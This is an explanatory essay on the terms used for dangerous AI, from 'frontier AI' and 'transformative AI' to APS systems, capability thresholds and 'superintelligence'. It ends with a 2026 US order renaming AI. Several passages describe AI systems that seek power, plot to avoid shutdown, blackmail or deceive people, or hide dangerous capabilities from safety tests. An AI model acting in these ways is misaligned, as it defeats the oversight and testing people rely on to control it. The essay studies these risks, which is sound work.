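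A related objection is that "advanced AI" lumps together products on sale today and systems that nobody has built. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, described a similar problem with "AI" alone. Policymakers often use it for what researchers call machine learning, which brings to mind superhuman systems when the subject is a narrow, fallible algorithm. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) calls "AI" a marketing term and prefers "automated systems" as the umbrella term, with specific names for products such as facial recognition. Specific names work well for existing products but are harder to supply for future systems, because nobody knows what those will look like.

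Anthropic uses "advanced AI" both for what it aims to develop and for what it warns about. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with developing "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Using the term both ways isn't dishonest if the same technology could benefit or endanger humanity, but an investor can't tell from the phrase whether the danger comes from the models Anthropic sells now.

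Press reports of the prospectus disagree about whether it describes blackmail by AI as a present or a future problem. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company says that AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents this as a concern about advanced future systems, and says Anthropic isn't alleging that Claude behaves this way now. The two reports may draw on different passages, but they will give readers different ideas of the present danger.

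One commenter on the 2023 guide suggests avoiding such confusion by writing "potential future AI systems" whenever a claim excludes existing ones.

### A dangerous capability leaves the frontier

"Frontier AI" refers to a clearer set of systems than "advanced AI" because only a few can be at the frontier at once. The guide considers the term very helpful for policies about the most capable current models, but warns that it may make a speaker seem sympathetic to industry, because the leading companies named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum. In Washington, "frontier" recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier", but the guide reports that it made one person think of American expansion and colonialism.

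The more serious difficulty appears when a capability spreads. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. People can download an open model and run it themselves, while the developer of a closed model controls access to it. Suppose a law defines frontier AI as the best models at any time, and requires developers to test whether those models can shut down a hospital's computers without human help. The table follows that ability through a hypothetical year. For comparison, "advanced AI" in the table means any model more capable than the best one available at the start of that year.

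| Month | What happens | Who can use the ability | Does "frontier AI" cover the model? | Does "advanced AI" cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Closed Model A is the first to have the ability | Its developer and approved customers | Yes | Yes |
| March | Closed Model B overtakes Model A | Approved customers of both companies | B only | Both |
| May | Open Model C catches up with Model A | Anyone with suitable computers | No | Yes |
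| December | Open Model D does the same on much cheaper computers | Many more people | No | Yes |

The law covers the ability while one company controls it, but no longer does once the public gets it. In January, the developer of Model A can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. By May, people are running copies of Model C on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor them or take the model back. The guide argues more generally that models behind the frontier may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a larger and more varied group will have access to them.

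The relative definition would still help. Hospitals would learn from tests of Model A in January what Model C could probably do in May, and they could use the four months to repair their systems. That isn't long for a hospital with old equipment. The real delay could be shorter or longer, because an average gap between open and closed models may not apply to every ability.

"Advanced AI" does better in the table only because its definition has a fixed starting point. If it meant "more advanced than nearly all other systems at the time", as the anonymous commenter uses it, it would also stop covering Model C. "Frontier AI" would still cover Model C if it were defined by dangerous capabilities, as in the definition the guide quotes from Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Under either name, a definition that specifies a dangerous capability would keep covering the systems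 that have it.

### "Catastrophic" in place of "existential"

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction complain that mild wording hides this danger. "Advanced AI could have catastrophic effects" and "AI could kill everyone" may express the same belief, but a busy reader might think the first refers to something much less serious, such as a power cut.

In the online discussion mentioned earlier, the complaint was mainly about the word for the harm. One participant preferred to talk about avoiding catastrophe because it sounds far more plausible and doesn't require winning an argument about extinction first. Another called this "highly obfuscatory", since "catastrophic" could describe a bank losing $500 million. The reply was that an AI that couldn't cause a catastrophe on that scale probably couldn't do anything existential, so preparing for the smaller event might help with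 the larger one. This is less convincing if a hostile AI would skip the smaller event and wait until it could cause the larger one.

"Catastrophic" is the more accurate word for someone who worries about a pandemic that kills millions, because "existential" would exaggerate that fear. But a writer who mainly fears extinction and says only "catastrophic" gives readers a poor idea of what is at stake. Adding a scale, such as "a global catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity", would exclude the bank example, and adding "or everyone" would make clear that extinction is included.

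One participant accused Anthropic of using "catastrophic" to obscure the danger. The participant said the company's website and papers never discussed extinction or disempowerment, and used "existential" only three times, indirectly.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's warning to investors goes further than that, because it mentions existential risks as well as catastrophic ones. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to say advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the public version of the filing uses the same words.

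None of the passages that reporters quoted as the company's existential warning contains the word "extinction". Nolan's headline added it, as did the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which said the company's work could lead to human extinction. Extinction is the most obvious existential risk but not the only one, so the newspapers' wording was plainer and narrower than the company's.

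The sentence the Los Angeles Times quoted begins "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". "Sufficiently" makes this claim almost impossible to disprove, because one can always say that a harmless system wasn't advanced enough. The sentence then limits the danger to systems that people fail to develop and deploy responsibly, which could suggest that a responsible company has little to fear. Anthropic corrects that impression by adding that it can't assure investors its efforts to reduce the risks will succeed.

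Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and downplays the danger quite a lot. He has a point about the grammar, because a sentence about "advanced AI systems" leaves out who will build them. CBS News wrote that Anthropic's own technology could pose the risk, but the quoted warning is about advanced AI in general. Still, the company doesn't exclude itself. IBTimes UK quotes it as saying that people "within our organization" have raised these concerns, and Boston 25 News quotes a passage that begins "Even if our own models do not cause such harm", where the company admits that they might.

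Anthropic's staff have spoken more bluntly, and an investor who knew their estimates would read "could pose" very differently. In early September, after one of the company's researchers resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) attributes a similar figure, for the next ten years, to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%.

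The risk section of a prospectus exists to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, so it is an unusual place to look for a company's views. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is still exceptionally long. Mills counts about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A reader could easily miss a mild phrase in a list of that length, but journalists noticed the word "existential" at once and put the warning in their headlines. The term "advanced AI systems" doesn't signal danger by itself, and could equally appear in a sentence about better customer service.

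## Can a term be built around the danger instead?

Someone worried about catastrophe could describe an AI system by what it might do to the world rather than by how clever it is. Several writers have proposed terms that do this, and the best known is "transformative AI", which Maas classes among the definitions by effect.

### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term "transformative AI" to explain what kind of AI the foundation Open Philanthropy cared about. He began by asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether AI could rival them, so he defined the term as AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

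He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to hire people.
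- It is itself the main cause of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky chose "transformative AI" as a broader term than "AGI" because a system might change the world through a few areas of science while lacking many human abilities. Such a system could pose different risks than a superintelligence would. The broader term also affects forecasts, because transformative AI could arrive in more ways than AGI could. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

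In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it describes, perhaps because they have heard talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

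An AI-designed plague as damaging as the Black Death would still fall well short of the industrial revolution on Muehlhauser's measures, so the AI behind it might not count as transformative. An AI that ended poverty and disease probably would. This makes the term awkward for people who warn about catastrophes, because it describes how much AI changes the world rather than whether the change is bad.

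It is also hard to say what would match the industrial revolution. In an online discussion of the term, one reader noted that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Software was a major part of that later growth, so one could argue that ordinary software has already been transformative. The reply was that the term is vague but refers to something important, and that nobody had offered a better way to describe it. That defence is reasonable in conversation, but the discussion was about forecasting the year in which transformative AI will arrive, and a forecast needs a clearer test of whether it has arrived.

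In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to improve the term "transformative AI" by dividing it into levels. They argue that all transformative technologies make practically irreversible changes to society, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how much of society changes and how extreme the change is.

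| Level | Potential effect | Comparison from history |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mostly in one area such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change as broad as that, and extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

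The lowest level is useful for discussing surveillance and swarms of armed drones, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think could irreversibly change policing or war without any further technical advance. But their scheme also changes the meaning of "transformative AI". Karnofsky uses the term for what they call "radically transformative AI", while they use it for AI that only has to change society as much as electricity did.

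*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines "transformative AI" differently, as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, and notes that there was no consensus on the threshold. The survey itself didn't use the term. It asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AI being able to do half of the tasks within 10 years, 90% of the tasks within 25 years and 99% of the tasks within 50 years. A forecast of "transformative AI" could therefore shift by 40 years depending on which share the forecaster had in mind.

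A sharper threshold would not answer every objection. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the transformation is what people are trying to predict: "it's the result, not the cause." To know which systems to worry about, people have to look for the properties that would cause the transformation.

### PASTA

In a later essay, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky named one possible cause, PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI, whether one system or many together, that can do essentially everything people now have to do to speed up science and technology. He hoped the new name would remove some "unnecessary baggage" from the debate over AGI, since he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

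He argues that a shortage of minds limits how fast people can invent things. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas. This is the self-sustaining research described in the previous section, and "PASTA" refers more directly than "AGI" does to the systems that could start it.

Karnofsky saw two dangers in this. People could use the resulting technology, such as biological weapons or robot armies, against one another. The systems might also develop aims that their makers never intended. For example, a system might do well in training whenever it gains control of more electricity, because advances in technology often have that effect. It might then start to pursue electricity for its own sake, and people might not notice the difference until the system was powerful.

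The definition requires AI to do essentially all of the work, so a system that did everything except the physical lab work would not be PASTA, even though it might still design a terrible pathogen. The definition also doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. The same reader who raised the growth of the economy argued that scientists of the past would say computers had already automated most of their work, including calculations, illustrations and simulations. The remaining steps might be automated just as gradually, without leading to an explosion. The reply was that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, but that this was unproven.

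The unwanted associations may also remain, since some people who work on AI risk now use Karnofsky's wording to define general AI.

### Prepotent AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger built their term around whether people could stop what AI had started. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they call an AI system or technology "prepotent", an existing word for "very powerful", if its deployment would meet two conditions:

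- It would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that they wanted to. Altering the direction of the change does not count as stopping it.

The condition about size roughly matches Karnofsky's transformative AI, so prepotent AI is roughly transformative AI that people can't stop. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided starting from superintelligence, because a system could be dangerous without many of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. They suggest three abilities that might each be enough. One is doing science and engineering better than all the world's leading experts combined. Another is copying itself and using up resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. They compare this with a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than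 it, because it only has to get past the immune system. The third is persuading nations to hand over control of their resources.

Critch and Krueger then argue that a prepotent system would probably kill everyone unless people took great care to prevent it. Humans need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Many large changes to the planet would eventually push conditions outside those limits, and by definition nobody could stop them. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive it. The argument is most convincing for a system whose makers gave no thought to human survival. Real developers would not choose a system at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much effort people put into safety.

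For arguments about extinction, "prepotence" has a clear advantage over "superintelligence". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on their work, suggests that a superintelligence would arguably threaten humanity's existence only if it were prepotent. A very clever machine that people could always switch off would not cause human extinction.

It would be extremely difficult to find out in advance whether a system was prepotent, because nobody can safely test whether all of humanity could stop it. Critch and Krueger list unrecognised prepotence as a separate risk, and say that avoiding it calls for a rigorous scientific theory. A system could also become prepotent without itself changing. If a war destroyed much of humanity's ability to respond, a system that people could once have controlled might become unstoppable.

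The term also excludes many catastrophes. If an AI caused a pandemic that killed 100 million people before doctors contained it, the AI would not count as prepotent, because people stopped the pandemic.

### Terms that wait for the outcome

*Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI* (Wood, 2023) uses the term "potentially catastrophic AI", which covers that pandemic. Wood means AI powerful enough to play a central role in the rapid deaths of, say, more than 100 million people, whether through misuse, a developer's mistake or an AI escaping human control. He prefers the term to "AGI" because it avoids arguments about whether a machine really understands what it is talking about.

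A lawyer's objection to proposed bans on AGI applies to such terms too. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule has to take effect before the harm, and a company can't tell from this definition what it must not build. The lawyer recommends crisp thresholds instead, and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

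The objection rules out a term that applies only after the disaster. Karnofsky's shorter definition has this problem, since nobody can be sure that AI is transformative until it has brought about the transition. Wood avoids it by including the word "potentially", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define their levels by potential effects. But someone then has to predict which systems have that potential. Two experts could accept Wood's definition, examine the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies, because one thinks it could help to kill 100 million people and the other thinks it would kill a few hundred.

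### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith defines dangerous systems by their properties, and chooses the properties to fit one particular argument. He wants to know whether AI might take power from humanity by 2070. His argument has six steps:

1. People will be able to build what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
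3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some APS systems will seek power after people start using them, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The later steps depend on the three properties in the name. Without any one of them, the argument fails at a different point.

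| Property | What it requires | Why the argument needs it | A system without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion | People could easily defeat a weaker system that sought power | An imaginary household robot that schemes to stay switched on but can't outwit its owner |
| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, based on a model of the world | Power is a means to an end, so a system has a reason to seek it only if it pursues something | A language model that writes a business plan on request but has no aim that the plan would serve |
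| Strategic awareness | Its model of the world represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people | A system can't plan to gain power if it has no idea what power would do for it | AlphaGo, a program that plans its moves but models only the Go board |

Carlsmith thinks planning and strategic awareness make AI different from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an APS system with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to contain it. Most definitions of AGI include neither property, and Carlsmith says people sometimes use the term to mean little more than "you know, the big AI thing".

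He does not claim that every APS system is dangerous. He set a low threshold so that the term would cover every system that matters, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the danger. In 2021, he gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that his whole argument would come true. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8% chance that APS systems, if feasible, would lead to this catastrophe. A year later, he had raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

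The properties can be hard to recognise. Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, planned ahead or only appeared to. He also says that confusion about ideas such as planning and objectives is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. Strategic awareness is close to the situational awareness in the review by Uuk and colleagues, so researchers have at least begun to test for something like it.

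"APS" also leaves out misuse, which was not Carlsmith's subject. The table uses four imaginary systems to show how differently the terms divide up the dangers. It uses "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense.

| System | Transformative? | PASTA? | Prepotent? | APS? | Potentially catastrophic, in Wood's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A design tool that helps terrorists make a virus, which kills 150 million people before doctors contain it | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes |
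| A group of programs that automates science and cures most diseases, under firm human control | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it plans and understands power | Yes, if it could also design weapons |
| Simple machines that copy themselves across every continent faster than anyone can destroy them | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI better than any human hacker that plots to avoid shutdown, but whose owners delete it within a day | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it could have caused deaths on that scale |

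Wood's term does best here, but largely because the table states what each system did. Someone judging the design tool before the attack would not have that information.

A writer could use several of these terms, one for each danger, but few readers would keep track of them. Wood alone proposed three, PCAI, SEMTAI and PHUAI, and had to explain how to pronounce them. The field already has dozens of terms, so a new one is worth adding only if it makes a distinction that ordinary words can't make in a sentence. "Prepotent" is a doubtful case because "AI that nobody could stop" is nearly as short and needs no explanation.

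### "Capabilities" in place of "intelligence"

A smaller change would be to drop only the word "intelligence". One AI safety researcher proposed in an online post that people discussing catastrophic risks talk about "capabilities" or "competence" instead, and replace "superintelligence" with "superhuman capabilities".

The post gives several reasons. "Intelligence" makes people think of consciousness and human emotions, which a dangerous system doesn't need. The word is also associated with harmful ideologies. Critics can dismiss each new achievement as not "true" intelligence, although a system's effects don't depend on whether the label applies. And the word suggests skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, though political skill might be more useful to a system trying to overpower people.

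A commenter replied that the new word naturally leads people to ask why anyone would build an AI that is highly capable of deception. If capabilities are separate items on a list, developers can apparently leave out the bad ones. The commenter thought that some methods of creating capabilities are so open-ended that deception could appear by accident, because deceiving people is useful for many different goals. Explaining this still seemed to require the idea of intelligence.

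The researcher agreed that people might draw the wrong conclusion, but thought it fairly easy to correct. A language model gains the ability to deceive people as a side effect of being useful to them and good at modelling the world, and chatbots had already deceived and manipulated users. The researcher also doubted that the term "intelligence" would work any better, since people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems tend to reject the argument about useful means too.

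The reply shows that a writer can answer the objection in a sentence or two. But without an explanation of why hacking, persuasion and deception might arrive together, a warning that lists them does sound like a complaint about badly chosen features. Another commenter suggested varying the wording and including phrases such as "cognitive ability", which make the connection between the abilities clearer. "Capability" alone could refer to the strength of a robot's arm.

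### Capability thresholds

AI companies already use specific capabilities in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous models. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability described in advance, then test their models against them and add protections when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which it applied to Astra, is one example.

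Anthropic has two such terms, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model and its testing, CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The nerve agent VX would be non-novel, because chemists have known how to make it for decades. A new virus built to spread faster than any natural one would be novel.

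Help with known weapons would mostly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, while help with new ones could make the worst possible attack much worse. Doctors and governments have also had time to prepare for known agents, but may have no vaccine, treatment or detector for a new one. Neither a single threshold for "dangerous biological knowledge" nor the term "AGI" would distinguish between these two kinds of help.

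Capability thresholds work well for risks from misuse. They apply to both chatbots and narrow design tools, and testers can check for the capability before release. A company can also use a threshold to decide when to act, which it can't do with the term "advanced AI". There will still be hard cases, such as a known virus with a few altered genes, but people can argue about those in terms of viruses rather than the nature of intelligence.

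The main drawback of such thresholds is that someone has to think of a danger before writing a threshold for it. *ARCHES* describes a possible future in which companies run entirely by AI take over finance, manufacturing and mining, and trade with one another until they no longer need human workers or customers. People would lose their economic influence over these companies, whose pollution and use of resources could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. This could happen without any of the companies designing a weapon or hacking anything, so a framework that covered only weapons and hacking would not cover this danger. A warning about "advanced AI" would at least include it. AI developers can add thresholds as people notice new dangers, but they may notice some too late.

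Tests can also miss a capability that is on the list. Testers can't safely release a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, so they have to rely on safer tasks that may be easier or harder than the real thing. Results also depend on the tools they give the model. In a test of weapons capability, a gap like the one between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 could put the same model on either side of a threshold. Failure may therefore only mean that the model needed better tools, although success does show that it has the ability.

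*ARCHES* adds the possibility that a system hides what it can do. This could happen without anyone planning it. If developers kept releasing the models that seemed harmless and retraining the ones that didn't, they could gradually select for models whose dangerous abilities don't show up in tests.

Even an accurate result can go out of date. In another example from *ARCHES*, one group releases a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and around the same time a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns about the algorithm, adopts it and becomes prepotent. Both groups could have tested their own work thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

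## What changes when the word is "superintelligence"?

Writers who fear human extinction often prefer the term "superintelligence" because it means, by definition, a system that people would struggle to beat. A list of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception and bioweapons can leave out how an AI could defeat everybody who tried to stop it.

An AI only as capable as a person would have about the same chance as a person of taking over the world. Plenty of clever and ruthless people have tried, and other people have always stopped them. To beat all of humanity, an AI would have to foresee people's moves better than they could foresee its own. Most definitions of AGI require only human-level ability, so someone who says "AGI could kill everyone" has much more to explain about how it would overcome people's resistance than someone who says "superintelligence could kill everyone".

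Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Talking Points Memo's opinion article *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* sums it up as a warning that extinction could follow if people create an intelligence vastly greater than their own before they know how to control it. The book itself makes a stronger claim, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that developers can't choose an AI's aims exactly, because they train it rather than writing its aims out. Almost any aims, they argue, would give a superintelligence a use for the energy and materials that people need to live. People would then try to stop it and lose, because it would be much better at planning and invention.

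The word "superintelligence" supports only the last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that people couldn't stop a system with the wrong aims. A chatbot could have the wrong aims today without endangering humanity, since people could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue separately that a superintelligent system would have harmful aims and that anyone can build one.

### Is "superintelligence" any less vague than "AGI"?

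*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers AGI too vague a term for policy but builds a national security strategy around superintelligence, which it defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as completely as Spain's conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, because it could speed up all its later military inventions. Rivals would be in danger whether that country kept control of the system or lost it. They could respond by covertly sabotaging the training of a model or by physically attacking data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state dares to seize dominance, because it expects the others to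 sabotage the attempt. The paper suggests that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

The strategy's central term, "superintelligence", is not obviously clearer than "AGI", the term it rejects. The words "vastly" and "nearly all" in its definition are no more exact than the wording of most AGI definitions. Hendrycks later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but its score stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't help a tester recognise anything far above that level. A test for superintelligence would also be harder to design. Testers can compare two chess programs by having them play each other, but if an AI recommended an economic policy that no economist had thought of, people might wait years to learn whether it was brilliant or mistaken.

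Still, people can more easily agree that a vague term doesn't apply yet when the thing it names is far away. In 2026, prominent people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. There was much less dispute about whether superintelligence had arrived, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the latest models as nowhere near it. That agreement would weaken as AI improved, when governments would need it most.

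Vagueness is also more dangerous in a strategy that relies on sabotage. A state has to attack before its rival finishes, so it must judge where a project is heading from its chips, its buildings and intelligence reports. If it mistook a large drug-research programme for a bid for dominance, it could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining "escalation thresholds" a "wicked problem", meaning one with no clear criteria for success.

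*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't rely on the word "superintelligence" when discussing dangers expected sooner. Its discussion of terrorism refers to AI hackers and AI virologists, which testers can look for now. "Superintelligence" therefore works better than "AGI" in the title of a strategy, but a general couldn't use either word to decide when to attack a data centre.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

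In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

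The ban would therefore be conditional rather than permanent. It would leave chatbots, medical tools and self-driving cars alone, so someone who used ChatGPT every day could sign without hypocrisy. It also wouldn't clearly prohibit an AI that only equalled people, unless the developer meant to go further. This narrow target made it easier for people with little else in common to sign, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

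"Outperform all humans" can mean outperforming each person individually or outperforming humanity as a whole. An AI might be better than every individual physicist and still achieve less than all the world's physicists working together. The argument about extinction concerns a system that could beat humanity as a whole, so a ban on any system that could beat each person individually would leave a margin for error.

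It is also unclear when a company would count as developing a superintelligence, because the forbidden system may already exist by the time engineers can test it. A legislature that wanted to carry out the Statement would have to choose some earlier sign, such as computing power or a model's skill at AI research. A short public appeal can reasonably leave that choice to lawmakers, but its signatories might disagree sharply about where the line should be.

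### Objections to the word

"Superintelligence" sounds even more like science fiction than "AGI" does. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that experts have been wrong to dismiss strange ideas before. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic power "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to treat ridicule as evidence against an idea, but it doesn't make superintelligence more likely, because scientists have also dismissed many ideas that were wrong.

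Other critics worry that the word makes the danger seem distant. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes superintelligence as the final step in AI's development, after today's narrow systems and then AGI. An official who accepts this sequence may decide to wait until AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people have to prepare in advance, because nobody would get a second chance after losing to a superintelligence. The step from AGI to superintelligence might also be short if AI took over AI research. Many people who warn about superintelligence don't think it is far off. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Hinton told US senators in September that Congress had about a year to act. But the word doesn't convey that urgency, so speakers have to add a forecast, which listeners may not believe.

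The hardest objection to answer is that AI can be extremely dangerous without being much cleverer than people. The tool that designed nerve agents in 2022 was not a superintelligence, and neither were the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Even a takeover might not require one. If an AI worked as well as a good engineer but fifty times as fast, it would finish a year's work in about a week, and its owner might run a million copies. Each copy would be no better than a good engineer at any single problem, but together they might be able to overpower humanity. People would disagree about whether to call the group a superintelligence.

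Warning about superintelligence doesn't imply that weaker systems are safe, so a book about extinction can reasonably focus on superintelligence. But a government that acted only on such warnings would do nothing about weaker systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* avoids this narrow focus despite its title, because it also covers terrorism and the gradual erosion of human control.

### Superintelligence as a product

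Some companies use the word for something they hope to sell. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning an AI that knows its users well and helps them achieve their own goals. In November, Mustafa Suleyman set out Microsoft's plan for a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people and stay within limits, and gave medical diagnosis as one example. He contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

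"Personal" describes whom the AI would serve and leaves open how capable it would be. An AI far above human ability that faithfully served its user would be very dangerous if that user were a terrorist. "Humanist" suggests limits on the system itself, which may take it outside the usual definition of superintelligence. Even if a program far surpassed doctors at diagnosing diseases, it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it could do nothing else, because it wouldn't exceed people in virtually all domains.

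The Statement on Superintelligence wouldn't prohibit that program either. A company's name for its system therefore wouldn't determine whether a ban applies, since a system advertised as superintelligence could fall outside every ban and one called an assistant could be prohibited.

### The United States renames AI

In June 2026, the Trump administration was still using the phrase "advanced artificial intelligence", as in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register. Donald Trump began to promote another name in September. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he wrote of "AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)" in a social media post on 21 September.

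The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stan could not find an official transcript and noted that news outlets' versions of the speech differ in places. "Artificial" can mean fake, as Trump suggested and as it does in "artificial smile", but in "artificial intelligence" it means made by people, as it does in "artificial light", which is real light.

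Shortly after the speech, Michael Drager, a State Department official, emailed the bureau that handles US diplomacy at the UN and other international bodies, telling staff to replace every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents and positions. The Associated Press obtained the email, headed "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", and Boston 25 News published the AP's report as *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’*. By the following day, US representatives were using the new term at the UN Security Council. They included Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

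China did not adopt the change. After a summit in Washington that week, Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "seemed to like" the new name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. On 26 September, its foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, but used the phrase "artificial intelligence technologies" in the same statement.

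### The order and the legal definition

On 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so the June order keeps its title.

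The order gives two reasons for the change: today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and they do more than imitate human intelligence. The Hindustan Times article adds that the administration also hoped to improve public opinion of AI when many Americans were worried about their jobs and electricity bills.

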